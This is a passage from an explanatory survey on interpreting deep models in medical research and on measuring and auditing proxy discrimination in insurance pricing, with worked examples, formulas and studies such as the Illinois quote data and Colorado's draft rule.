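The knee study is harder to reconcile with Shen's view. For years, researchers had compared simple models of pain that used the standard grade, and the results suggested that most of the racial gap in pain came from outside the knee. Comparing these models could not correct that conclusion, because they all used the same inadequate measurement, and a comparison only works if it includes the right variable.

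But the knee study gives the other side little support either, since nobody has managed to interpret the network. It did provide evidence that the X-rays contain information the grades leave out. Similarly, ophthalmologists had little reason to look for sex differences in retinal photographs until Poplin and colleagues showed that a network could find them, and much of the later work, including Yamashita's, followed from that. In both cases, the first useful result was the accuracy of a deep network, which required no explanation method.

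It is difficult to judge whether explanations led to hypotheses that nobody would otherwise have formed. Somebody would probably have tried fragment length in Alzheimer's disease eventually, because it was already popular in cancer research. Goodfire calls its contribution "hypothesis triage", which seems about right, because the analysis prioritized an idea that was already available. The pale eyelid margin is a better example of an idea that might never have occurred to anyone, but it has the least evidence behind it. The retinal vessel features that Delavari and colleagues verified are the best example so far of an explanation adding something new that then survived a test.

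Shen is right about what counts as evidence. Goodfire's claim rests on a logistic regression with 11 measured features, and it would be just as strong if someone had thought of fragment length without interpreting a network. But Shen seems too optimistic in assuming that scientists will have the right variables to compare. Interpreting a network is one way to find more of them, and it does little harm as long as a separate test follows.

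### Why equally accurate models can use different factors

Suppose men's and women's retinas differ in vessel angle and in colour. Each factor alone identifies a person's sex correctly 80% of the time, and within each sex their errors are independent. A model that uses only the angle has an accuracy of 80%, and so does a model that uses only colour. A model that uses both is right whenever the two factors are both right, and has to guess when they disagree:

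$$0.8^2 + \tfrac12 (2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2) = 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80.$$

So all three models are equally accurate. Someone who analysed the first would report that the network uses vessels, and someone who analysed the second would report colour. Both would be right about their model, and both factors are real. (AUROC does differ, at 0.80 for either factor alone and 0.90 for both together.) The earlier examples of unstable rankings involved features that were nearly interchangeable because they were strongly correlated. Here the two factors are unrelated within each sex, and we still can't tell from accuracy which of them a model uses.

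Something like this happened with the retina, where a routine preparation step determined which factor the researchers found. Before training, Dieck and colleagues enhanced the contrast of their photographs, which made the vessels clearer and evened out the colours. They found no colour difference between the sexes, although Yamashita and colleagues had. The network's predictions on raw and enhanced photographs overlapped little, and they took this as a sign that colour does carry information about sex.

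Findings from other retinal models also conflict. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) reports a model with an AUROC of 0.93 on its own data and an accuracy of 78.6% on 252 photographs from elsewhere. The model did worse on eyes with disease at the fovea, which suggests that it relied partly on that area. Dieck and colleagues, however, got their strongest signal from the optic disc. The model that Lang and colleagues examined was more likely to predict "male" when the vessels behind the retina were more visible, the reverse of what earlier research suggested. Lang and colleagues suspected that short-sightedness or pigmentation differed between the men and women in the dataset.

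The choice of inputs also limits what an analysis can find. Qu, Li and Zhao (2026), in *MethConvTransformer*, trained a different network to detect Alzheimer's disease, and their analysis implicated methylation near genes involved in immune signalling and fat metabolism. The network was built to take methylation data as input, so the analysis could hardly have implicated fragment length. Their model also generalised to an independent cohort, which is a reason not to conclude from Goodfire's data on 25 people that methylation generalises poorly.

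The evidence researchers need depends on the claim. One model is enough to suggest that fragment length differs between people with and without Alzheimer's disease, and new blood samples can confirm it, even if another network might have used something else. To claim that fragment length is the main difference, or a better marker than methylation, researchers would have to train many models and compare the measured factors directly in the same people. No number of models would show that short fragments help cause the disease.

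Murdoch and colleagues recommend a stricter rule against interpreting any part of a model that changes under reasonable changes to the model or the data. This is sensible for claims about which factor matters most, but it seems too strict for filtering hypotheses. It could have discarded colour, which mattered in some retinal models but not others, and which two teams then confirmed by measuring it. Stability doesn't guarantee much either, because every retrained model is trained on the same photographs, so all of them could use eyeliner.

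Following up factors that appear in only a few models produces more false leads. If researchers test 40 factors unrelated to the outcome at the usual 5% significance level, about two will pass by chance. They should therefore use another dataset to retest any factor that passes before calling it a finding.

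## Finding permitted features that stand in for a barred one

A scientist who finds two correlated factors can investigate both. An insurer that may charge for only one of them has a harder problem, because the amount its model adds for the permitted factor can include a charge for the barred one. In the worked example, the blind model adds 110 for X, and 60 of that comes from D. To find such a figure for a real model, an auditor has to compare the blind price with a price without proxying, and people disagree about what that second price should be.

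### Three prices for the same customer

In their 2022 paper, Lindholm and colleagues start from the *best-estimate price*, which is the expected cost Y given everything the insurer knows, including D:

$$\mu(x,d) = E[Y \mid X = x, D = d].$$

The blind price averages the best-estimate price over D:

$$\mu(x) = \sum_d \mu(x,d)\,P(d \mid x).$$

These weights amount to a guess about the customer's D. In one of the paper's simulations, 80% of smokers were women, so a neural network trained without gender set higher prices for smokers to cover the costs of childbirth.

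The *discrimination-free price* uses the same weights for every customer:

$$h(x) = \sum_d \mu(x,d)\,P^*(d).$$

X still affects this price through the best estimate, but it no longer affects the weights. Half of the insurer's customers have D, so equal weights are a natural choice:

$$h(1) = 0.5 \times 250 + 0.5 \times 150 = 200,$$

$$h(0) = 0.5 \times 200 + 0.5 \times 100 = 150.$$

X now adds 50, its own effect on cost. When the weights come from the portfolio, this is the earlier partial dependence calculation applied to a model that includes D. The insurer therefore has to train on D before averaging it out.

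| Price | X = 1 | X = 0 | Average with D | Average without D | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-estimate | 250 with D, 150 without | 200 with D, 100 without | 240 | 110 | 130 |
| Blind | 230 | 120 | 208 | 142 | 66 |
| Discrimination-free | 200 | 150 | 190 | 160 | 30 |

Removing the proxying cuts the gap between the groups from 66 to 30. The remaining 30 arises because customers with D are more likely to have X (80% against 20%), and X raises anyone's cost by 50.

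In their discussion note, Lindholm and colleagues argue against forcing insurers to remove the rest. If a rule required prices to be unrelated to D, an insurer could not use a feature that had a correlation of 0.1 with D in its portfolio, while a competitor with no such correlation could, even if the feature predicted claims equally well at both companies. A regulator who wants affordable insurance for people with D may still care about the 30, but would need a rule about outcomes because a ban on proxies won't remove it.

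### The choice of weights

In the worked example, the weights hardly matter. If D = 1 has weight w, the price is 100 + 50X + 100w, so changing w shifts everyone's price by the same amount.

The weights matter more when the effect of a permitted feature X depends on the barred feature D. In the smoking example from the 2022 paper, smoking adds 0.027 claims a year for women and 0.007 for men. Any smoking surcharge between those two figures is "discrimination-free" under some choice of weights. Using the portfolio's gender shares as weights gives a surcharge of 0.016, less than a third of the 0.053 in the blind price.

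Lindholm and colleagues leave the choice of weights fairly open. One criterion they suggest is that the insurer should collect enough money overall. With the portfolio's own shares as weights, the prices would cover 110.77 claims when there were 112, and raising the weight on women from 44.8% to 48.3% closes the difference. The criterion is sensible, but where several sets of weights meet it, an insurer could pick the one that suits it commercially, so an auditor should ask how the insurer chose.

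The portfolio of current customers may also be the wrong population to measure. Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026), in *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, point out that a regulator may care about prospective customers, who can differ in composition from current ones. Changing the reference population can change the measured effects on protected groups.

Miao and Pesenti (2026), in *Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing*, instead look for the smallest change to a price's underlying probabilities that makes the price insensitive to small changes in D. Their method also covers several barred factors at once, though an exact solution may not exist in that case.

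### A measure of proxying for a whole portfolio

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, turn the comparison into a single number. They call a price free of proxy discrimination if it has the form

$$c + \sum_d v_d\,\mu(x,d),$$

where the constant c and the weights $v_d$ are the same for every customer, no weight is negative, and the weights add up to at most 1. This covers all the discrimination-free prices above. It also covers flatter ones, because charging everyone the same amount can't discriminate between customers. For any price π, the measure is then

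$$\text{PD}(\pi) = \frac{\min_{c,\,v} E\big[\big(\pi(X) - c - \sum_d v_d\,\mu(X,d)\big)^2\big]}{\text{Var}(\pi(X))}.$$

PD is the share of the variance in prices that the closest proxy-free price leaves unexplained. The numerator averages squared differences, so it is zero only if the price matches a proxy-free price for practically every customer. An auditor can apply the measure to a price list without seeing the formula behind it, but needs a good model of how costs depend on X and D.

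For the worked example, a price of this form adds 50(v₀ + v₁) for X, which is at most 50. The blind price adds 110. The closest fit therefore adds 50 and leaves 60X unexplained. Half of the customers have X, so a term kX has a variance of k²/4, and

$$\text{PD} = \frac{60^2/4}{110^2/4} = \frac{900}{3025} \approx 0.30.$$

The measure also avoids a problem with conditional Shapley values, which gave D a value of 16.5 whether or not D affected costs. If D had no effect and X really added 110, the blind price would equal the best estimate and PD would be zero.

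### Where the measure can mislead

The limit on the weights catches insurers that exaggerate X. If the insurer charged 220 for X instead of 110, customers with D would pay even more on average and the prices would be less accurate. PD would rise to about 0.60.

The same limit applies to ordinary profit margins. Suppose the insurer adds 20% to the discrimination-free prices, making them 240 and 180. X now adds 60 to the price, and PD is (10/60)², or 0.028, although nobody has inferred anything about D. Lindholm and colleagues say that multiplying a price by a positive number doesn't change its PD. Their own example contradicts this, since the price 0.5 + 2X has a PD of 1/4 and 3X, the same price rescaled and shifted, has a PD of 4/9. An auditor should scale prices back to the average cost before computing PD.

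PD can also be zero when a model does infer D. Suppose 40% of customers with D had X, compared with 60% of the others. The blind prices would be 190 with X and 160 without it, so X would add 30. The model would be giving customers with X a discount because they probably don't have D, and this would be an inference about D just as the surcharge was. But a price that adds 30 for X is allowed, with weights that add up to 0.6, so PD is zero.

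The 2026 paper includes a case like this and counts it as free of proxy discrimination. The 2022 paper describes the same effect as "masking": when most smokers are men, who claim less, the blind price understates the risk from smoking. Customers without X in the reversed example would pay 160 instead of 150 and could reasonably object. An auditor would find this by comparing the blind price with the discrimination-free price.

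### Tracing the proxying to particular features

A regulator who sees a high PD will want to know which features cause it. Lindholm and colleagues take the part of the price that the closest fit leaves unexplained, Λ, and ask how much of its variance each feature accounts for:

$$\text{PD}_i = \frac{\text{Var}\big(E[\Lambda \mid X_i]\big)}{\text{Var}(\pi(X))}.$$

These figures needn't add up to PD when features are correlated or interact, so the paper also divides PD among the features with Shapley values, which do add up. Both calculations let correlated features vary together, so a feature can appear to contribute to PD because it correlates with the real proxy, just as conditional Shapley values assign importance to genes that a model doesn't use.

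They tested the measure on a motor insurer's records from around 2000, covering 165,511 policy-years and 41,608 claims. The insurer recorded customers' ethnicity in five groups but didn't use it for pricing. One group made about 36 claims per 100 policy-years, and the others made between 23 and 26. The table also gives the share of price variance that lies between ethnic groups.

| Price | Share of variance between groups | PD |
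|---|---|---|
| Best-estimate | 0.0892 | 0.00924 |
| Blind | 0.0639 | 0.00277 |
| Discrimination-free | 0.0533 | 0 |

Removing the proxying leaves most of the difference between the groups, whereas in the worked example it left less than half. The PD of 0.00277 makes the effect look smaller than it is because it is a ratio of squares. Its square root is about 0.05, so proxying typically moved a price by about 5% of the standard deviation of prices. The researchers judged this effect to be material after comparing it with deliberate distortions of the model.

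The effect was also concentrated in a few customers. PD was highest for drivers aged about 20 in the group with the most claims. The largest contribution came from a rating factor with five levels, whose name the researchers withheld for commercial reasons. About 17% of the high-claim group were at the third level, compared with less than 2% of every other group. Given the sizes of the groups, roughly two thirds of the drivers at that level were in the high-claim group, which made up only 9% of the portfolio. The other third paid more because they resembled that group, like the customers in the worked example who have X but not D. For some drivers at the third level, proxying added as much as 0.06 expected claims a year, when the average driver made 0.25.

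An average over a portfolio can hide such cases, so it makes sense to report the effect for each customer in money. In *A scalable toolbox for exposing indirect discrimination in insurance rates*, Côté, Côté and Charpentier (2025) do this by taking the blind premium and subtracting a premium that controls for D. In the worked example, the difference is +30 for customers with X, who pay 15% more than the discrimination-free price, and −30 for the rest.

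Côté and colleagues applied this to about 768,000 insured vehicles in Québec, treating a poor credit score as the barred factor. If the insurer left out credit scores, most customers would get a modest discount, but a minority of those with poor credit could pay 15–30% too much. These figures come from the researchers' own models of claims, so they show what a blind model could do with such data but don't establish that the insurer overcharged anyone.

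### Why correlation with the barred factor is a poor test

A simpler and very common check measures how well the permitted features predict D. It tests only one of two necessary conditions because, as explained earlier, D must also affect costs among customers with the same X.

Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu (2026), in *Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination*, show how the two conditions combine. Suppose a customer without X has a blind price of 120 and a 20% probability of D. If we change X in the cost model but keep that probability, the price is 0.2 × 250 + 0.8 × 150 = 170, so the direct effect of X is 50. Updating the probability to 80% then raises the price to 230, and this increase of 60 is the proxy effect. It equals the change in the probability of D (0.6) times the difference that D makes to cost (100), so there is no proxying if either number is zero.

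Correlation with D measures only the first of these numbers. The second was small in one of the paper's case studies, which used 172,559 insurance records and 11 rating factors. A classifier predicted gender from the rating factors with an AUROC of 0.62. The expected claim rate for women was only 7.7% higher than for men with the same rating factors. When Abootalebi and colleagues changed one rating factor at a time, the median direct effect was 9.6% of the average premium and the median proxy effect was 0.24%.

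Proxying can also reduce a difference between groups, as it did for the most influential category in that study. Customers in this category were more likely to be women but made fewer claims. Because the model used the category as a proxy for being a woman, it raised their price a little, which offset part of their discount for belonging to the category.

Proxying can also happen when no single feature correlates with D. For example, everyone with D in a city might either rent in the north or own a home in the south, while everyone else owns in the north or rents in the south. If these four groups are equally large, neither district nor home ownership correlates with D, but the two together determine it exactly. A blind model that can combine features will then charge for D in full, and an insurer that checked the features one by one would not detect it.

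Predicting D from all the features together would catch this. As with medical images, if a good classifier predicts D no better than guessing, that can rule out proxying by the model. But a high AUROC shows only that proxying is possible, and even with a middling AUROC, D may be nearly certain for a few customers, like the drivers at the third level of the motor insurer's rating factor.

A more informative test is to put D back into the pricing regression and see whether the other coefficients change. In the worked example, the coefficient on X falls from 110 to 50. Huang and Hooker regard such a shift as direct evidence that the feature is acting as a proxy, and suggest the test as a way to meet New York's requirements for insurers. They also describe a test that depends less on the choice of model, but it can only show that a feature could act as a proxy. A neural network has no single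 coefficient for X, so the auditor would have to compare predictions instead, as Côté and colleagues do.

### Which routes from D to the price are legitimate

None of these calculations depends on why X and D are associated. Many writers on causation think the reason should matter. They use *causal graphs*, in which arrows run from causes to effects, to separate D's direct effect on a decision from effects that pass through other features. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) holds that whether an indirect effect is justified depends on the feature it passes through.

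A gap of 30 remains under the discrimination-free price. Most people would probably accept it if X is high annual mileage and people with D tend to choose jobs that involve driving. Many would not accept it if X is an address in a dangerous district where landlords once forced people with D to live, even though the arithmetic is the same.

*A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination* (2016) deals with this by asking someone to list the "redlining attributes", the features that carry discrimination. Which features belong on the list can't be determined from the data. The method then measures the part of D's effect that passes through the listed features and treats it as discrimination if it exceeds a threshold. Effects through other features count as explainable.

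Two other causal definitions are too blunt for the insurer. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) describes "no unresolved discrimination", under which every route from D to the decision must pass through an acceptable feature, called a resolving variable. If X is acceptable, the blind price satisfies this definition, because D can affect the price only through X. The insurer could then keep charging 110.

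The *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) defines "no proxy discrimination" to mean that changing a proxy must not change the decision at all. If X counts as a proxy, even the discrimination-free price fails this condition, because X adds 50 to it. The first definition allows the whole 110 and this one allows nothing, so neither isolates the 60. Côté and colleagues avoid this problem by referring to proxy effects rather than proxies, which seems more useful because a real risk factor can also have a proxy effect.

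The association between X and D may also come from a common cause. *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019) gives the example of a car insurer whose customers' religion is associated with their accident risk, although religion doesn't cause accidents. Any premium based on driving records will then differ on average between religious groups. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* would exclude such non-causal associations from an estimate of discrimination.

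That is a reasonable way to treat the 30, but it doesn't justify the 60. Grabowicz and colleagues point out that a blind model can discriminate through associated features even if the protected attribute doesn't cause them. They also argue that the measured direct effect of the attribute shouldn't depend on the direction of its causal link with those features. Their argument is convincing in the insurer's case, because the insurer overcharges customers who have X but not D however the association arose.

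Lindholm and colleagues show that, with portfolio weights, the discrimination-free price equals E[Y | do(X = x)], the expected cost if someone set X to x, provided that D influences both X and cost and no unrecorded factor does the same. If income affects both X and cost but the insurer has no data on it, then the 50 is partly an effect of income. The price would still involve no inference about D, but the insurer could no longer defend the 50 as the cost that X causes.

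### The data that the method needs

To compute the discrimination-free price or PD, the insurer needs to know D for at least some customers. The 2022 paper acknowledges that this is a serious difficulty. Few insurers record religion or sexual orientation, and customers may find the questions intrusive or answer them untruthfully. The measurement may also face legal challenges.

Complete records may be unnecessary. The 2026 paper cites earlier work in which the same researchers trained one neural network to estimate both the costs and the probability of D from data that included D for only some policies. (Insurers can also infer D from names and addresses, which introduces errors of its own.)

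The method also needs a reliable cost estimate for every combination of X and D, which is hard to get for small groups. In the smoking example, the claim rate for men who smoke is based on only four claims. With two more claims, it would have exceeded the rate for women who smoke, and the correction would have raised the price for smokers instead of lowering it. Those numbers are invented, but a real insurer with dozens of rating factors will have many combinations with as little data, so it should report the uncertainty in the correction as well as the correction.

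Some combinations of permitted and barred features never occur. Lindholm and colleagues give the example of an insurer that records education and has customers who went to a girls' college. Their discrimination-free price requires the expected cost of a man with a degree from a girls' college. The insurer could give women all the weight in the price, but that stops working if other customers went to a boys' college. It then has to either assume that gender has the same effect whatever college someone attended, which its data can't confirm, or stop using that information.

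## Auditing a model's outputs with statistics

To compute a discrimination-free price, an insurer needs claims records and a good model of what its customers cost. A regulator or consumer group often has neither, but it can request quotes for different customer profiles. With enough quotes, it can work out whether groups with similar risk pay different prices. Finding out whether a particular feature acts as a proxy is much harder, and a popular test can both flag features that aren't proxies and miss ones that are.

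### Choices to make before collecting quotes

Huang and Hooker describe a procedure in which the auditor makes every choice in advance. An auditor who picked the control variables or the acceptable gap after seeing the prices could steer the result, even without meaning to.

The auditor first picks a criterion. *Conditional demographic parity* requires people with the same legitimate risk factors to face the same prices whatever their group, although in practice the test compares only average prices. The other option is a test for proxies, described below. The auditor then fixes:

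- the barred factor, and a way to infer it if nobody has recorded it
- the legitimate factors to control for
- the output to study, such as a premium or an approval
- the largest acceptable gap and the significance level
- the formula for the standard errors
- a sample of customer profiles that resembles the insurer's real customers.

The auditor requests all the quotes within a short period, in case the insurer updates its model, and stores them with a digital fingerprint that would expose later changes. For parity, the next step is a regression such as

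$$\log P_i = \mu + \beta A_i + \gamma \cdot x_i + r_i,$$

where $P_i$ is the price, $A_i$ is 1 for the protected group and 0 for everyone else, $x_i$ holds the legitimate factors, and $r_i$ is whatever the equation fails to explain. At equal measured risk, the price ratio between the groups is $e^\beta$, so β = 0.1 means that the protected group pays about 10.5% more.

The measured gap depends heavily on which factors the auditor accepts as legitimate. In the worked example, an auditor who controls for nothing finds that customers with D pay 66 more. An auditor who accepts X as legitimate and controls for it finds no gap, because the blind price depends only on X. Controlling for X removes the whole gap, including the 60 that arises because X is a proxy for D.

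### Making the firm prove that the gap is small

An ordinary significance test assumes there is no gap, so the firm passes unless the data provide enough evidence of one. The test can miss a large gap when the sample is tiny, yet a huge sample will lead it to flag a gap of a few cents.

*Equivalence testing*, which comes from drug regulation, reverses the starting assumption. If δ is the largest acceptable gap, the auditor assumes that the true gap is at least δ in one direction or the other, and the firm passes only if the data rule this out. To test at the 5% level, the auditor computes a 90% confidence interval for the gap. The firm passes if the whole interval lies between −δ and δ, and fails if the whole interval is outside that range. Otherwise the verdict is "insufficient information".

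Suppose the largest acceptable gap is $18 a year, and an auditor tests three insurers.

| Insurer | Estimated gap | 90% interval | Ordinary test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $4 to $8 | Significant gap | Pass |
| B | $20 | −$15 to $55 | No significant gap | Insufficient information |
| C | $40 | $30 to $50 | Significant gap | Fail |

Insurer B does better than insurer A under the ordinary test because less data is available on B. Equivalence testing removes that advantage, which makes sense when the firm controls the model and can supply more data.

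More data can be expensive, though. Suppose a pilot study of 200 quotes estimates the gap with a standard error of $10. By Huang and Hooker's formula, an insurer whose true gap is $5 would need

$$200 \times \frac{10^2 \times (1.645 + 0.842)^2}{(18-5)^2} \approx 730$$

quotes for an 80% chance of passing. (The 1.645 corresponds to the 5% level and the 0.842 to the 80% chance.) If its true gap were $15, it would need about 13,700. Statistics also can't determine what the margin should be. Huang and Hooker take theirs from existing proposals, and they say that a better basis would be the harm that a gap does to customers.

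### Standard errors when the model has no randomness

The width of the confidence interval depends on the standard error. Ordinary regression software assumes that each price is a simple equation plus a random error, and that the errors have the same typical size σ for everyone. The variances of the estimates are then the diagonal entries of

$$\hat\sigma^2 (X^\top X)^{-1},$$

where the matrix $X$ (not the insurer's feature) holds the auditor's variables.

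But a pricing program normally returns the same quote every time for the same customer, so the leftover $r_i$ is the part of the insurer's formula that the auditor's equation omits, rather than random error. It might include a surcharge in certain territories, for example. If those territories are mostly in minority areas, the leftovers will be larger there, and a single σ will misstate the uncertainty.

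Some uncertainty remains because the auditor has seen only a sample of the possible profiles. Huang and Hooker show that a different formula handles this correctly:

$$(X^\top X)^{-1}\left(\sum_i x_i x_i^\top \frac{\hat r_i^2}{(1-h_i)^2}\right)(X^\top X)^{-1}.$$

Here $x_i$ is the row of $X$ for profile i. The estimator uses each profile's own residual and gives it extra weight if the profile is unusual, as measured by $h_i$. This estimator is called HC3. Statisticians have long used it for ordinary data whose errors vary in size, so an auditor needs no special software.

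The correction can make standard errors larger or smaller. In Huang and Hooker's data on 34 insurers, the corrected standard errors ranged from 0.69 to 1.78 times the ordinary ones, and for 14 insurers the difference was more than 15%.

### Car insurance quotes in Illinois

The data came from a 2017 investigation of car insurance by the news organisation ProPublica, which had quotes from the 34 insurers for the same imaginary customer in 923 Illinois zip codes. She was a 30-year-old schoolteacher with excellent credit and no accidents, and she drove a 2016 Toyota Camry. The average quote was $482 a year in the 104 zip codes where at least half of the residents were not white, and $356 elsewhere. That is 35.5% more, but insurers' losses per vehicle were only 11.6% higher in those 104 zip codes, according to the state's figures.

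Huang and Hooker controlled for those losses and for whether a zip code was in Chicago. They set two margins, requiring the gap to be within $18.51, or 5% of the average premium, and the price ratio to be between 0.80 and 1.25, a range borrowed from employment law.

All 34 insurers failed. Their prices were 9% to 43% higher in minority zip codes than in white zip codes with comparable risk, or $34 to $158 a year. (The dollar figures apply each insurer's percentage to the average premium across all of them, $370, so they aren't the exact amounts that each insurer charges.)

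Any insurer that meets the 5% margin also meets the price ratio test, so the margin decided every case. On the price ratio alone, 17 insurers would have passed, 9 would have failed, and 8 would have had insufficient information. The new statistical methods did not change the parity result, because an ordinary significance test also flags all 34 insurers.

The data have serious limits. They describe neighbourhoods, so a white customer in a minority zip code gets the same quote as a Black neighbour. They cover one type of driver, and the gap might be larger or smaller for a young man with poor credit. The regressions explain on average only 44% of the variation in prices, and some of the rest may reflect legitimate factors, such as an insurer's own claims history in an area. The insurance industry objected that losses across the market are a poor guide to any one insurer's risk. The loss figures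 were also several years older than the quotes. Some of the 34 companies belong to the same group and have identical results, so the 34 results are not independent.

Even so, the gaps are large and all in the same direction. They are good evidence that drivers in minority areas pay more than the state's loss figures justify, but they don't show the cause.

### The proxy test

To look for a reason, Huang and Hooker tested whether the loss figure was a proxy for race, since it was the only rating variable in the public data. They used the coefficient-shift test from the previous section, adding race to a price regression to see how far the loss figure's coefficient moved.

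A shift means little unless it is large compared with its standard error. If $\hat\phi$ and $\hat\phi'$ are the coefficients before and after adding the barred factor, then

$$\text{Var}(\hat\phi - \hat\phi') = \text{Var}(\hat\phi) + \text{Var}(\hat\phi') - 2\,\text{Cov}(\hat\phi, \hat\phi').$$

According to Huang and Hooker, standard practice treats the two regressions as independent and drops the last term. But both regressions use the same quotes, so an unusual sample shifts both coefficients in the same direction, and its effect mostly cancels out of the difference. This would be true even if prices were random.

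Restoring the term reduced the standard error by 92% on average. At Metropolitan Property & Casualty, for example, the coefficient moved by 12.5%, which was 1.3 standard errors under the usual formula and 15.7 under the corrected one. The threshold for significance was 1.645. The shift was significant at none of the 34 insurers under the usual formula and at all 34 under the corrected one. At 16 insurers it also exceeded 10%, the minimum Huang and Hooker had chosen for flagging a company.

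This result adds less to the parity test than it seems to. Adding a variable to a regression shifts the existing coefficient by the new variable's coefficient times a measure of the association between the two variables. Here, the new coefficient is the parity gap, and the association between minority areas and losses is nearly the same for every insurer because they all quoted for nearly the same zip codes. Each insurer's shift is therefore about 0.09 times its parity gap, so a significant gap will usually come with a significant shift.

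The 10% threshold also gives odd results because it depends on how strongly an insurer's prices follow the loss figures. USAA Casualty, with a parity gap of 9.5%, was flagged, while State Farm, with a gap of 25%, was not, because its prices follow the loss figures several times more closely.

### Why it matters whether the auditor regresses prices or costs

The worked example allows a check that Huang and Hooker don't carry out. A good test for proxies should detect the 60 that X adds to the blind price by standing in for D.

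If an auditor regresses the blind price on X, the coefficient is 110. Adding D to the regression doesn't change that coefficient, because X already accounts for every price exactly. The drop from 110 to 50 described earlier appears only if the auditor regresses customers' actual costs instead of the price.

| What the auditor regresses | Coefficient on X, without D | Coefficient on X, with D | Shift |
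|---|---|---|---|
| Blind price | 110 | 110 | 0 |
| Actual cost | 110 | 50 | 60 |

So the test finds the proxy only if the auditor has data on costs. An auditor who has only prices and includes all of the model's inputs in the right form will never see a shift, however much proxying there is.

A price regression can also show a shift when there is no proxying. Suppose D has no effect on cost, and the insurer charges each customer exactly what they cost, which is 100 + 50X + 40M, where M is high mileage. Of the customers with D, 75% have high mileage, compared with 25% of the others. Among customers with the same D, mileage is unrelated to X. If the auditor doesn't know about mileage, the coefficient on X is 62 when the regression omits D and 50 when it includes D. This 19% shift is enough to flag the insurer, even though it did not charge anyone for D.

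A shift in a price regression therefore shows that the barred factor is associated with something the auditor left out that affects prices. In Illinois, this could be an unjustified surcharge in minority areas or a legitimate factor missing from the data. To tell which, an auditor would need each insurer's claims by area. The 16 flags are not evidence that the loss figures are a proxy for race, and the insurers may not use those figures.

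Huang and Hooker mention that in 2007 the Federal Trade Commission applied the same test to claims costs to see whether insurers' credit scores were proxies for race. Lenders face an extra difficulty because nobody knows whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid.

### Colorado's draft rule

The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, released in September 2023, would have required life insurers that use outside consumer data to run a similar audit on themselves every year.

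Under the draft, an insurer estimates each applicant's race and then compares approval rates and premiums between groups. It may control for age, gender, tobacco use, and the type and size of the policy. It must run further tests only if a gap is statistically significant and is at least 5 percentage points for approvals or 5% of the average premium. An insurer with few minority applicants could therefore pass despite a large gap, a problem that equivalence testing solves.

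The further tests measure shifts in coefficients. If the coefficient of any outside variable changes by any amount when the insurer adds race, the variable counts as unfairly discriminatory and the insurer must fix the problem. The draft applies this test to approvals and premiums rather than costs. An insurer with a simple additive price formula would see no shift even if its variables were strong proxies, while one with a more complicated formula would almost always see a small shift even if its variables were not.

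The American Council of Life Insurers, a trade group, proposed an alternative in June 2024. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) describes the proposal as a regression that controls for the output of the insurer's own model and so measures only the gaps that the output doesn't explain. This could catch employees who override the model unfairly, but it would miss any gap the model itself produces, including the whole 60 in the worked example.

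Colorado has adopted neither version. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) excused life insurers from describing their tests in the annual reports due in December 2024 and December 2025, but said later reports should include these descriptions. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, the regulator reissued the bulletin on 10 June 2026 and now excuses life, car and health insurers from describing their tests until the state adopts a testing rule.

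### Inferring race from names and addresses

US mortgage lenders must record applicants' race, but other lenders are generally not allowed to, and insurers rarely do. Auditors often infer race instead. Colorado's draft rule requires this, and New York's 2024 circular allows it.

The usual method starts from the racial makeup of people with a given surname in the census and updates it with the person's address:

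$$\Pr(r) = \frac{a_r\, b_r}{\sum_k a_k\, b_k}.$$

Here $a_r$ is the share of people with that surname who belong to racial group $r$, and $b_r$ is the share of that group's members who live in the person's neighbourhood. Suppose 40% of people with some surname are Black and 60% are white, and a neighbourhood has 3 in every 10,000 of the state's Black residents and 1 in every 10,000 of its white residents. The probability that someone there with that surname is Black is (0.4 × 3) / (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1), or about 67%. This method is called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). A newer version, BIFSG, also uses first names.

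The formula assumes that, within a racial group, people's names are unrelated to where they live. That isn't quite true, because relatives often share a surname and live near each other.

In 2013, the CFPB and the Justice Department ordered the car lender Ally to pay $80 million over discriminatory loan prices, in a case that relied on estimates of borrowers' race. Republican staff in Congress later called the method "junk science".

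Xin and colleagues measured the errors on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. They gave each voter the label that BIFSG rated most probable. Overall, 81% of the labels were right, but the errors were uneven. The method labelled 91% of white voters correctly and only 65% of Black voters, and it labelled 32% of Black voters as white. (The paper's accuracy figure of 73.9% for Black voters is the share of those labelled Black who really were.)

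### How the errors change the measured gap

Mislabelling mixes the groups together. If $n_{k \to j}$ people from group $k$ get the label $j$, and $\tilde n_j$ people get that label in total, the average for the label is

$$\tilde\beta_j = \frac{1}{\tilde n_j}\sum_k n_{k \to j}\,\beta_k,$$

where $\beta_k$ is the true average for group $k$. Of the voters labelled Black, 22% were white, and of those labelled white, 11% were Black. Both errors make the groups look more alike than they are.

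Xin and colleagues matched each voter to the average car insurance premium for their zip code, age and gender. By self-reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters'. Mixing alone would have reduced this gap to $1.71, but it rose to $3.42 when the researchers used the inferred labels. With those labels, the gap was still about 30% too large after they controlled for age, gender and neighbourhood income, poverty and unemployment. For Hispanic and Asian voters, the inferred labels made the uncontrolled gaps slightly too small.

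The method's use of addresses probably explains the inflated gap. It often labels Black drivers in mostly white areas as white, so the people it labels Black come disproportionately from mostly Black areas. If insurance costs more in those areas, the inferred gap will be too wide. The effect is probably stronger here than in an insurer's own records, because these premiums vary only by zip code, age and gender.

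An auditor's estimate of a racial gap also depends on how they use the probabilities. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) tested the two common approaches on mortgage records that included applicants' true race, using probabilities inferred from location alone. Assigning a race only to people above a probability threshold overstated the gap in approvals, while weighting everyone by their probabilities understated it.

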